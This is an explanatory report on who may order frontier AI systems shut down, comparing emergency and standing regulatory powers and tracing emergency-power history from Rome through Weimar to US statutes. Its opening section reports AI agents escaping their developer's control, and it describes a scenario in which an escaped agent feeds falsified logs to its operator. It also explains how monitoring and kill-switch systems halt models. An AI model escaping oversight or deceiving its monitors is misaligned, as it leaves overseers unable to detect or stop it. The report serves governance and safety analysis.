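# Emergency shutdown authority versus standing regulatory powers over frontier AI systems

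## What it means to shut down an AI system, and who might order it

A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop running an AI system, or to cut off access to it, in whole or in part. This report concerns frontier AI systems, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time and which companies usually build with very large amounts of computing power. A government can issue shutdown orders under either of two kinds of authority. Officials may use an emergency power only after a declared or defined exceptional event, and it departs from ordinary procedure. A regulator holds a standing power and uses it continuously, through licences, inspections, tests and reporting duties, and shutdown orders can be one of its tools.

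Officials can use emergency shutdown authority only after an exceptional event, whereas standing regulatory powers do not require one. In practice, the two also differ in whether anyone in government was already monitoring the system. Emergency powers are not necessarily faster, since they can take days to invoke, and a regulator with standing powers may be able to shut a system down within the hour.

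In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing escaped onto the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, half of American adults wanted a pause in AI development, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026). In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. In October, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could yet swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

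### How a hosted model runs, and how it stops

Developers train a model on chips in a data centre, which process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, but customers of a commercial model normally never have the weights, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. They send requests to the developer's servers through an API, an interface between computer programs, and receive only the answers.

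A hosted model is easy to stop, at least mechanically, because every request has to cross a network, pass a check on the customer's account and reach a machine that holds the weights. A break at any of these points ends the service. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND as saying "You literally unplug a cable," though Vermeer also thought that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

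OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a more refined version, a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the process in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find a problem serious enough to stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until service returns. OpenAI's public products run on a more centralised set-up,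 which the company says it can already take offline.

The shutdown itself takes 35 seconds once someone has decided on it, but the decision takes longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring detecting something worrying. For the gravest alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. These times are for a company that owns the machines and reads its own logs, and a government would start with less access to both.

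A shutdown order would also have to go to someone who can carry it out. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji distinguish several levels at which someone can interrupt a system, from the chips up to the network, and note that a cloud provider or data centre operator, rather than the developer, may control the switch at a given level. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, trains it further and runs it on rented machines, under a contract that leaves the original developer no operational control. An order to the developer would not stop that system. The machines running it are also harder to find than one might expect, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

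### Short of a full shutdown

Most of the useful measures are milder than switching everything off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) provides an early catalogue of them, using an approach borrowed from cybersecurity incident response.

The mildest measure is throttling, in which the developer caps the number of requests per hour. This hampers an automated campaign but barely affects someone asking a few questions a day. Next, the developer can cut off some users, either by blocking particular accounts or by blocking everyone except an approved list, which might include emergency services. This depends on how well the developer knows its users, and people who reach the model through another company's app are hard to identify. The developer can also disable capabilities by filtering out answers that look like malware or viral genomes, removing web browsing and other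 tools, or limiting how far the model may act without a human. It can withdraw the newest version and return customers to an earlier model, provided the earlier one lacks the same fault. A more severe step is to remove the whole model from the market, perhaps with a ban on its return until independent reviewers approve. The most severe is to destroy the model, which, unlike the other measures, nobody can reverse.

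These gradations matter because a full stop becomes more disruptive the longer a model has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that few users yet depended on either. Abruptly removing a model that hospitals or power companies have built into their work could itself cause deaths. If a full stop is the only available measure, whoever has the authority to order it will hesitate. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would therefore require developers to be able to throttle or suspend their systems as well as shut them down.

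Partial measures have their own weakness, because choosing the right one requires knowing what has gone wrong. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company under attack considers keeping its approved customers connected, but cuts off everyone after realising that the attackers could hijack those customers' accounts. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly conclude that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may take several broad interventions at once.

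### Training, internal use, release and copies

"Shutting down" a model can mean stopping any of four things, and an order that stops one may not affect the others. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of them separately. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also suspended inference in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one. In September it finished a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and chose not to release it, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages with different safeguards. OpenAI made these decisions about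 its own systems, so they show that it is technically possible to stop the stages separately, but not whether an outside authority could tell which were still running.

A ban on public release leaves the developer free to use the model internally, and the agents in the July incident came from internal use. A ban on training does little about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that governance would then have to turn to inference. They also treat post-training, the further training of a finished model, as an activity that needs its own restrictions. Downloaded copies of open-weight models are the hardest to stop, because an order to the developer does not affect copies on other people's machines.

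### Four ways to arrange the power

Suppose a town is worried about fires in its theatres. It could rely only on emergency power, leaving owners alone until something goes wrong and then allowing a fire officer to clear the building. This places no burden on careful owners, and the state steps in only when few people would object. The approach is attractive for AI too, because companies whose models never cause trouble would never have to deal with the authority.

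The officer lacks the knowledge needed to order a shutdown sensibly. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials first need to know where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. An authority that has never dealt with the company has to start on these questions during the emergency. Barnett and colleagues add that the technical means of halting AI must exist before anyone needs them, and that some, such as chips that can prove their location, do not yet have working prototypes. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss the related argument that deep uncertainty about what AI will be able to do is itself a reason for governments to build institutional capacity now. A defender of emergency power can answer that the statute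 should require companies to keep a working switch and a staffed telephone line. That seems right, but companies would have to meet this requirement every day, so the arrangement would already be turning into a standing regime.

A town could require every theatre to file a fire plan and report every fire without giving anyone the authority to close one. Perez finds this pattern in American state laws on AI, which require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a system. These duties can still do some good, since a company that must disclose a danger may prefer to deal with it first. Vermeer doubts that companies will reliably do so, because a company that shuts down a system disrupts its own operations and puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

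A third town requires every theatre to hold a safety certificate. The certificate is a licence, meaning official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and which the authority can make conditional, suspend or revoke. The power to close a theatre is then part of continuing regulation, and the officials who use it have already inspected the building. The drawback is that every theatre must pay for inspections, including the many that would never have burned, and someone must define a safe theatre. For frontier AI, the equivalent definition is far from finished. Licensing also faces political resistance. A US executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing for the development of new models. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that controls of the kind they describe would greatly expand governmental authority, but they expect that regulating dangerous AI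 after its release would require far more invasive measures, if it were possible at all.

The last town has no fire law, so on the night of the fire its officials use the noise by-law, which may let them silence the band but not empty the hall. Governments improvise in the same way. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two models made by the developer Anthropic. An existing law is available immediately, but the conditions that trigger it and the actions it permits were set for another purpose. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to supply proper standards and a defined process.

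These arrangements can coexist. In late 2026, some US states impose continuing duties, while the federal government has resorted to improvising.

### Seven questions

Klaassen and Frazier complain that the lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Seven questions reveal such gaps, and they apply equally to a Roman magistrate and an AI regulator: what event or finding must occur before anyone may use the power (the trigger), who decides, on what evidence, how fast, how far the power reaches, who reviews the decision, and when the power ends. The table gives the answers for an imaginary theatre in a town that has both a fire officer and a certificate.

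| Question | Fire officer's emergency closure | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An immediate danger, such as smoke or a locked exit | None for the duty itself; a breach of conditions for suspension |
| Decider | The officer on the spot | The licensing office |
| Evidence | What the officer can see | Plans, inspections and alarm tests |
| Speed | Minutes | Weeks, or a day for an urgent suspension |
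| Reach | One building | Every theatre in town |
| Review | A court, after the closure | An appeal, usually before revocation takes effect |
| End | After 48 hours, unless a magistrate renews it | When the owner has made the repair |

In the last rows, judicial review means that a court examines whether an official decision was lawful. A sunset is a fixed time limit after which a power or order lapses unless renewed, such as the 48 hours here.

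The theatre analogy makes emergency shutdown look simpler than it is, because anyone can recognise smoke. The danger in a frontier model may be visible only to specialists, many of whom work for the company that would be subject to the order. Perez therefore separates the question of how much evidence a shutdown requires from the question of whose knowledge counts in judging it. The evidence may also be false. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent feeds falsified logs to the firm running it, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

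A clear allocation of authority also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and the man died ten days later.

Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that the analysis retained, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, mostly nobody had clear legal authority to do so. For physical harms and for systems that act on their own, the technical means were mostly missing. The incidents range from biased risk scores to robots, so the proportions are a poor guide to frontier models, but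 they do suggest that a shutdown can fail for lack of either legal authority or technical means.

The question of when a stop ends gets the least attention. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a stopped system may run again. A theatre closed because of a locked exit can reopen once the owner unlocks it and shows the officer. For an AI model, someone has to decide what counts as a repair and who must be satisfied that it has worked.

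## Emergency powers from the Roman dictatorship to modern statutes

Under the Republic, the Romans tried to settle in advance when an emergency power would end. Their solution was the dictatorship, a lawful office with a narrow task and a short term, and most later writers on emergency powers start from it. The word acquired its modern sense only after Sulla and Caesar had held the title of dictator.

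### The Roman dictatorship

In ordinary times, two consuls headed the Roman government for a one-year term, and either could obstruct the other. When a crisis looked too serious for this arrangement, the Senate could propose that the consuls appoint a dictator. One of them then named him in a nighttime ritual, and an assembly ratified his authority. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) stresses the rigid rule that the consul could not name himself. A consul who agreed that there was an emergency would have to take orders from someone else, so he had a strong reason to resist appointing a dictator unless the danger was real.

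The dictator received a specific task, usually to fight a war or put down a disturbance in the city. His authority within that task was nearly absolute, and the consuls stayed in office under him. He had little power outside it. He depended on the Senate for money, could not judge civil cases, and could not start an offensive war. Custom obliged him to resign once he had completed the task. On the traditional account, he also had to leave office after six months even if the task was unfinished, and nobody could renew his term. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years and finds that none overstayed his term or used the office to appoint a successor.

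Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of the *Discourses on Livy* from the 1510s, argued that a republic needs an office like the dictatorship. Republics act slowly because each official needs the agreement of others, and some dangers require a faster response. Without a lawful way to act quickly, a republic must either follow its procedures and perish or break them to survive. Breaking them may work, but it gets people used to excusing violations for good ends, and someone with bad ends will later exploit that habit. Machiavelli therefore wanted the laws to provide in advance for every emergency. To those who blamed the dictatorship for Caesar, he replied that "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces." Caesar had an army and a following, and would have found another title. Machiavelli thought Rome was ruined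 because citizens held commands for too long.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter turned this admiration into a set of rules in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), which compared Rome with modern Germany, France, Britain and the United States. Rossiter thought democracies would keep needing concentrated power in crises and should plan for it. Two of his rules come almost directly from Rome: whoever will hold the emergency power must not decide whether it is needed or when it ends.

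The Roman record is weaker evidence than Machiavelli and Rossiter thought. The military dictatorship had passed out of living memory by the time Romans began writing history, so the early cases are doubtful. Recorded practice also contradicts a strict six-month limit, and the duty to resign when the task was complete may have mattered more. Many of the ninety dictators had very small jobs. Consuls appointed some to hold an election in their absence, and others to drive a ceremonial nail into a temple wall to protect against plague. Such narrow tasks gave a dictator little opportunity to become a tyrant, so far fewer than ninety cases test whether the office's limits prevented tyranny.

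The office's decline is perhaps more instructive. After the Second Punic War ended in 201 BC, Rome fought long, distant wars in which a short-term commander was of little use. The Senate instead extended the commands of ordinary generals, which is the "length of command" that Machiavelli blamed. From 121 BC, it responded to trouble at home with a decree urging the consuls to see that the Republic came to no harm. The decree suspended no law, defined no task and set no time limit. It only gave the Senate's moral support to whatever a consul then did. Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, and he and later Caesar took the title without the old limits. Caesar became dictator for life shortly before his murder in 44 BC. The well-designed original office did no harm, but it gave no protection either, because politicians had found ways around it.

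Machiavelli's other example, Venice, has a similar flaw. He praised the city for reserving urgent decisions to a few citizens, presumably the Council of Ten. Venice created that council in 1310 to deal with a revolt and made it a regular part of the state in 1355.

### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

The German constitution of 1919 gave emergency power to a directly elected president. Under Article 48, if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures necessary to restore them, using the army if needed. He could temporarily suspend seven basic rights, among them personal liberty, free expression, assembly and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, without delay and revoke the measures if it demanded. The article left the details to a later statute, which the Reichstag never passed.

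Unlike in Rome, the president both decided that there was an emergency and used the emergency powers. Limiting him therefore depended on the Reichstag's right to make him stop.

The jurist Carl Schmitt supplied the best-known theory of emergency power. In *Dictatorship* (1921), he distinguished a commissarial dictator, who is commissioned under the existing constitution and suspends parts of it to save it, from a sovereign dictator, who abolishes the constitution to make a new one and claims to act for the people as its source. The Roman office was commissarial, and Schmitt placed Article 48 in the same class, but argued that its list of seven rights did not limit the other measures a president might take. A year later he wrote, in a line Ackerman quotes, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt meant that no rule can specify in advance what will count as an emergency, so whoever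 makes that judgement stands above the rules. This is a serious point about triggers, but it does not follow that one person must make the judgement. The Romans had divided it between the Senate and a consul who could not benefit.

Friedrich Ebert, the Weimar Republic's first president, used Article 48 on 136 occasions by the usual count. Many were in 1923 and 1924, when the republic faced hyperinflation, communist risings and Hitler's failed putsch in Munich. The article arguably helped the republic through its first years, but Ebert also used it for economic measures that parliament would normally have debated, and later governments continued the practice.

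The Reichstag's power to revoke emergency decrees failed as a check in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority and could not get his budget through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, as Article 48 entitled it to do. Hindenburg then used a different article to dissolve the Reichstag, and issued a new version of the decree while there was no parliament to revoke it. In the September election the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107. The new Reichstag was too divided to govern and too frightened of another election to resist, so Brüning and the two chancellors after him ruled largely by decree. Between 1930 and 1932, the number of laws the Reichstag passed each year fell from 98 to five, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to around sixty.

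On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended personal liberty, freedom of the press and other rights until further notice. Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks, and an election was five days away. The police used the decree to arrest the government's opponents. On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliamentary approval. The fire decree remained in force until 1945.

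The decree also exposes a problem in Schmitt's distinction. On paper it was commissarial, a temporary defence of the state against communist violence, but it served to destroy the constitution it invoked. The distinction depends on the dictator's purpose, which nobody can check while the dictator is in office. It is harder to establish how much of the collapse Article 48 caused. With so many seats held by parties hostile to the republic, the Reichstag might have failed under any constitution, and West Germany's founders concluded that a democracy must also restrict parties that seek to abolish it. Still, Article 48 let politicians govern without a majority for almost three years, which gave them less reason to seek one.

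### Renewal by rising majorities

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), distinguished two models of modern emergency powers. Under the constitutional model, which descends from Rome, the constitution itself provides for an exceptional regime. Under the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that gives the executive special powers for the occasion. They observed that established democracies had hardly used their constitutional emergency articles in recent decades, even after serious attacks, and had legislated instead. A statute has the advantage of leaving parliament and the courts in their normal roles, but nothing marks it as exceptional, so it may remain in force after people have forgotten the reason for it.

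Two and a half years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman worried about a cycle in which every attack produces a repressive law and no law ever goes away, and proposed an emergency regime that would be clearly temporary. An executive may declare an emergency only after an actual attack that kills many people and threatens to recur. A "clear and present danger" would not suffice, because security services always report serious dangers, in documents the public cannot read. The executive may act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature is not sitting. After that, the emergency lapses unless legislators renew it, and each renewal requires a larger majority, a mechanism Ackerman calls the supermajoritarian escalator.

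Suppose an emergency begins on 1 January, the legislature is in session, and all 100 of its members vote. If the first extension lasts two months (Ackerman would also accept three), the votes run as follows.

| Period | Votes needed to continue | Votes against that would end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 January | None, the executive acts alone | None |
| 8 January – 8 March | 51 | 50 |
| 8 March – 8 May | 60 | 41 |
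| 8 May – 8 July | 70 | 31 |
| 8 July – 8 September | 80 | 21 |
| Each two months after that | 80 | 21 |

A government that loses a vote cannot immediately declare a new emergency with a simple majority. The threshold falls as slowly as it rose, from 80 percent to 70 after two months, then to 60, then to a simple majority.

Ackerman expects the escalator to change behaviour long before the largest majority is required. An executive that will need opposition votes to renew the emergency has a reason to act moderately beforehand. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it twice to prove that they take the threat seriously, and then refuse. Because the escalator also gives the executive a motive to hide whatever has gone wrong, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. Innocent people detained by the police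 would receive compensation.

Ackerman roughly tests whether enough legislators would ever refuse a renewal, using an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard of fifteen votes in the House of Representatives. With all 435 members voting, 175 could block a renewal at the 60 per cent stage and 88 at the 80 per cent stage. On the scorecard, 176 members had sided with the union 60 per cent of the time and 115 had done so 80 per cent of the time, which is barely enough at the lower stage and comfortably enough at the higher one. But members cast those votes on a range of issues, many of them in calmer moments, and the same House had overwhelmingly passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks.

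South Africa's constitution has a short version of the escalator. A declaration lasts at most 21 days, a simple majority can extend it once for up to three months, and every further extension needs 60 per cent of the National Assembly. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, more than the 240 required, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. A 70 per cent stage would have required 280 votes, forcing it to find allies. Poland instead limits an emergency to 90 days, with a single extension of 60. Ackerman considers this worse because a government that still faces the danger on day 151 has to choose between giving up and breaking the law, much as Machiavelli had argued.

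Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objected to having a separate constitution for bad times, an idea they linked to fashionable talk of leaving the real one behind. Ackerman accepted that the United States would not amend its Constitution and proposed an ordinary framework statute, but Congress can amend a statute by simple majority, even the day before a vote that needs 80 per cent. The escalator also applies only to a declared emergency, so a government that can pass a permanent surveillance law with 51 votes has little reason to ask for a temporary one that will soon need 60. This would be a return to the legislative model, and it may be the most likely way for Ackerman's scheme to fail.

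### Acting outside the law, or trusting the executive

Machiavelli, Rossiter and Ackerman all want the law to provide for emergencies. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of the main national traditions, distinguishes legalists, who share this view, from extralegalists, who think the state should respond to a grave crisis outside the law.

*Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) gives the most careful version of the extralegal position. An official who believes that a catastrophe requires an unlawful act may commit it, but must openly admit what was done and why. The public may then ratify the act, for instance through a statute that protects the official, or let a prosecution go ahead. Because officials cannot know in advance which the public will choose, they will break the law only when they are very sure it is necessary. Gross wants to protect ordinary law, because a rule that judges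 stretch to cover one desperate case can then be used in less desperate ones. Ackerman shares this worry and points to *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

Rome tested something like Gross's proposal through the Senate's decree. The consul Lucius Opimius acted on it in 121 BC and had Gaius Gracchus's followers killed. A prosecutor put Opimius on trial, and an assembly acquitted him. The Senate issued the decree more often after that. In 63 BC Cicero executed five conspirators without trial, won great applause, and went into exile for it five years later. His exile shows that the public can refuse to ratify such acts. But the risk of punishment did not make them rare, and the outcome depended heavily on who held power at the time of judgement. Ackerman objects that officials who have come to treat illegality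 as a virtue can also play on the public's fear while it is deciding.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), reject both the elaborate rules and the confession afterwards. They argue that security and liberty trade off, so a sensible government will accept less liberty when a threat grows. In their view, the executive is best placed to judge how much less, because it has the information and can act quickly, while judges have neither advantage and tend to defer in emergencies anyway. They concede that executives make mistakes but deny that judicial review would remove more mistakes than it adds. They also doubt that emergencies permanently reduce liberty, noting that many restrictions disappeared after past wars.

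The argument for letting the executive act quickly is strong in the first days of an emergency, and Ackerman too would let it act alone for a week. The argument that the executive deserves deference because it has better information is weaker than it looks. Ackerman notes that the security services almost certainly know little just after a surprise attack, since they would have prevented it if they had known about it. Their information advantage is therefore smallest when they ask for the most deference. That advantage should grow with time, but others will also have more opportunity to examine the files.

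David Dyzenhaus took up this last point in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). If judges cannot handle secret evidence, a state can create a body that can. Britain had done so for some deportation cases, with a tribunal in which security-cleared lawyers examine secret material on the suspect's behalf. Dyzenhaus fears sham review more than no review at all. A "legal black hole", where no law applies, is at least visible, but in a "grey hole" the detainee has some procedural rights, though too few to affect the result, and the government can claim that it is obeying the law.

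Nomi Claire Lazar's *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) rejects the assumption, shared by Schmitt and many of his critics, that normal and exceptional times are different in kind. Governments weigh order against rights every day, for example when they quarantine a patient or close a road. In an emergency the weights change, but officials remain answerable for how they balance the two. Lazar and Dyzenhaus both returned to the theme in chapters of *States of Exception in American History* (Gerstle and Isaac, eds., 2020). History partly supports Lazar, since few emergencies start and stop cleanly and governments usually introduce their measures over months or years. If she is right, a legislature gains less than it hopes from defining the exceptional event and more from deciding who must keep justifying the measures. That would be a reason not to rely on the declaration alone,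 but not a reason to reject Ackerman's escalator, which is designed to make officials justify themselves.

### How governments have used emergency powers

Roughly nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions, and the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done the most to compare them. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), they built an index from six elements of these provisions and used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar cases, to identify six types of emergency constitution. The index measures what the texts permit, not how governments behave. Their later article, *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), uses natural disasters to study behavior, because they strike regardless of what a constitution contains. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, for disasters of similar severity, more people died where the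 constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, although one would expect a government with more emergency power to save more lives. They also found that human rights suffered more afterwards where declaring an emergency was easier. They favor the explanation that some governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

Katz and McCubbins, in *Constitutions of Exception*, likewise argue that clauses allowing the suspension of a constitution threaten democratic stability. Neither result is conclusive, because countries do not receive their constitutions at random. A country with a history of coups and weak public services may well write broad emergency clauses and also handle earthquakes badly. Still, any large practical benefits from strong emergency powers should have left some sign in the data, and none appeared.

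The United States shows in more detail how emergencies persist. In 1973 a Senate committee found that emergency declarations dating back to 1933 were still in force and kept some 470 statutory powers available to the president. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act never defines an emergency, but it requires a president who declares one to name the statutes he intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it, and every six months both houses are supposed to meet and consider ending it. Under the original Act, the two houses could end an emergency without the president's signature.

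In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress cannot make binding decisions without sending them to the president. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act two years later, and a resolution to end an emergency now goes to the president like any other bill. The president can veto it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto, however long the emergency has lasted. Under Ackerman's design, by contrast, continuing an emergency becomes harder as time passes.

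At the end of 2025, more than forty national emergencies were in force. The oldest dated from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Presidents have kept renewing it even though the hostages came home in January 1981. Most of the others also support economic sanctions on particular foreign states or groups, so the total doesn't measure threats to American liberties, but it is good evidence that yearly renewal is a weak check when the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. Similarly, Israel's parliament has to renew a state of emergency at least once a year but can do so by simple majority, and Ackerman reported in 2004 that the country had been under one since its foundation.

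By the same date Congress had ended only one American emergency by resolution, the one for Covid-19. President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency anyway. Congress failed to end the contested emergency that President Trump declared at the southern border in February 2019 to get money for a wall it had refused to fund. In one of the polls that Weitzman (2021) collects, 37 per cent of respondents approved of the declaration and 55 per cent disapproved. Both houses voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House could not override him. The same sequence followed that autumn. Posner and Vermeule rely on politics to restrain the executive, but here a majority of the public and of both houses was not enough. *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) argues that political controls can sometimes work better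 and faster than legal ones. That seems possible, but such controls need a procedure in which a majority can win.

Zicchittu (2026) observes that emergency powers often become routine, and parliaments lose their central role, without any explicit breach of constitutional rules. A court that looks only for breaches would therefore find little to correct.

American courts have stopped presidents who claimed powers that no statute gave them. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and 55 days after the order the Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power five years earlier and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out what is now the standard test. Presidential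 power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent (a "zone of twilight"), and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Jackson, who had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, suspected that emergency powers tend to cause emergencies. His opinion cites Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution, which German governments had invoked more than 250 times in thirteen years.

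After 1952, presidents had good reason to base emergency actions on a statute. The most useful has been the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate a wide range of foreign transactions. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. These included a 10 per cent baseline for all trading partners, up to 25 per cent for Canada and Mexico, and up to 145 per cent on certain Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). As the law firm Paul Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*,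 the Court reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not necessarily include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The Court did not decide whether a long-standing trade deficit is an emergency.

The ruling also took much longer to have any effect than *Youngstown* had. Lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful in 2025, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2026) they paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court struck them down. By then importers had been paying for most of a year, and the government had collected over $130 billion. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records that the government imposed replacement tariffs within hours under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The ruling still constrained the government, because Section 122 caps the rate at 15 per cent and limits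 the duration to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

If shutdown orders for AI systems follow this pattern, they will be easy to start and hard to end wherever the same official declares the emergency, issues the order and renews it. A sunset clause will help only if someone else must vote to continue the order. A legislature's right to cancel the order will be of little use if the executive can veto the cancellation, as in the United States, or dissolve the legislature, as in Weimar Germany. Courts will probably enforce the limits of a statute but hesitate to decide whether a model is dangerous. Unless they suspend the order during the case, a company could win after its customers have left. The trigger matters less than legislators tend to think, because an executive that applies the definition itself can usually satisfy it. Ackerman's preferred trigger, an attack that has already happened,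 would come too late for a system that officials want to stop before it does harm. Officials will also be tempted to improvise if the procedure is slow or missing, as with the export controls of June 2026. Unlike the people whom emergency governments detained, who were often unpopular and poor, AI developers can afford good lawyers and have millions of users who notice when a service disappears. That should make a needless shutdown shorter, though it could equally make a necessary one harder to sustain.

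## Militant democracy and the German party bans

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 by lawful appointment, as leader of the largest party in the Reichstag. Emergency power under Article 48 gave no protection, because it belonged to the president who had just appointed him. Militant democracy, a response to that failure, is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who would use its freedoms to abolish it, even if they have not yet broken any law. Its first advocate thought of it as an emergency measure, but West Germany turned it into a set of standing powers, the most serious of which only a court can use.

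### Loewenstein and Popper

The term comes from Karl Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer, had emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power. He argued that fascism was a technique for gaining and holding power, with almost no programme behind it, and that it worked only in democracies. A fascist party could use free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to make democratic government look hopeless, while its uniformed militia frightened opponents. The Weimar Republic had resisted weakly. It passed a law for its own protection after the foreign minister Walther Rathenau was murdered in 1922, but Bavaria defied the law and the courts weakened it. The republic's ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months.

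Loewenstein considered the objection that repression can't kill an idea. Bismarck's law against the socialists, in force from 1878 to 1890, had failed to kill socialism. He replied that fascism was not an idea, so the precedent did not apply. This is the weakest step in the argument, since governments easily believe that their opponents have no real convictions. He concluded from it that "Democracy must become militant." He compared the situation to a siege and thought that governments could temporarily suspend fundamental rights, as they had in the First World War.

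*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) sorted the laws that European democracies had passed into fourteen groups. They included bans on parties, uniforms and private armies, restrictions on the press, and special political police. In most countries the government decided which parties were subversive, and only some allowed an appeal to a court. Loewenstein most admired Czechoslovakia, where a 1933 statute let the government dissolve any party it judged a danger to the republic. Membership was enough to prove guilt, but an administrative tribunal made the final decision on whether a dissolution was lawful.

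Loewenstein credited such laws with keeping fascism under control wherever democracies had adopted them, but the evidence was thin. By his own account, the Scandinavian fascists were negligible and Belgium's had just suffered a severe defeat at the polls. Finland is a better example, because its government used the laws that had crushed the Communists against the far-right Lapua movement too, and the country remained a democracy. Estonia is a much worse example. Its leader, Konstantin Päts, used emergency powers in March 1934 to suppress a far-right movement that had good prospects in the coming elections. Loewenstein admitted that Estonia had become a one-party state but expected this to be temporary. The country held no free multi-party election before the Soviet occupation in 1940.

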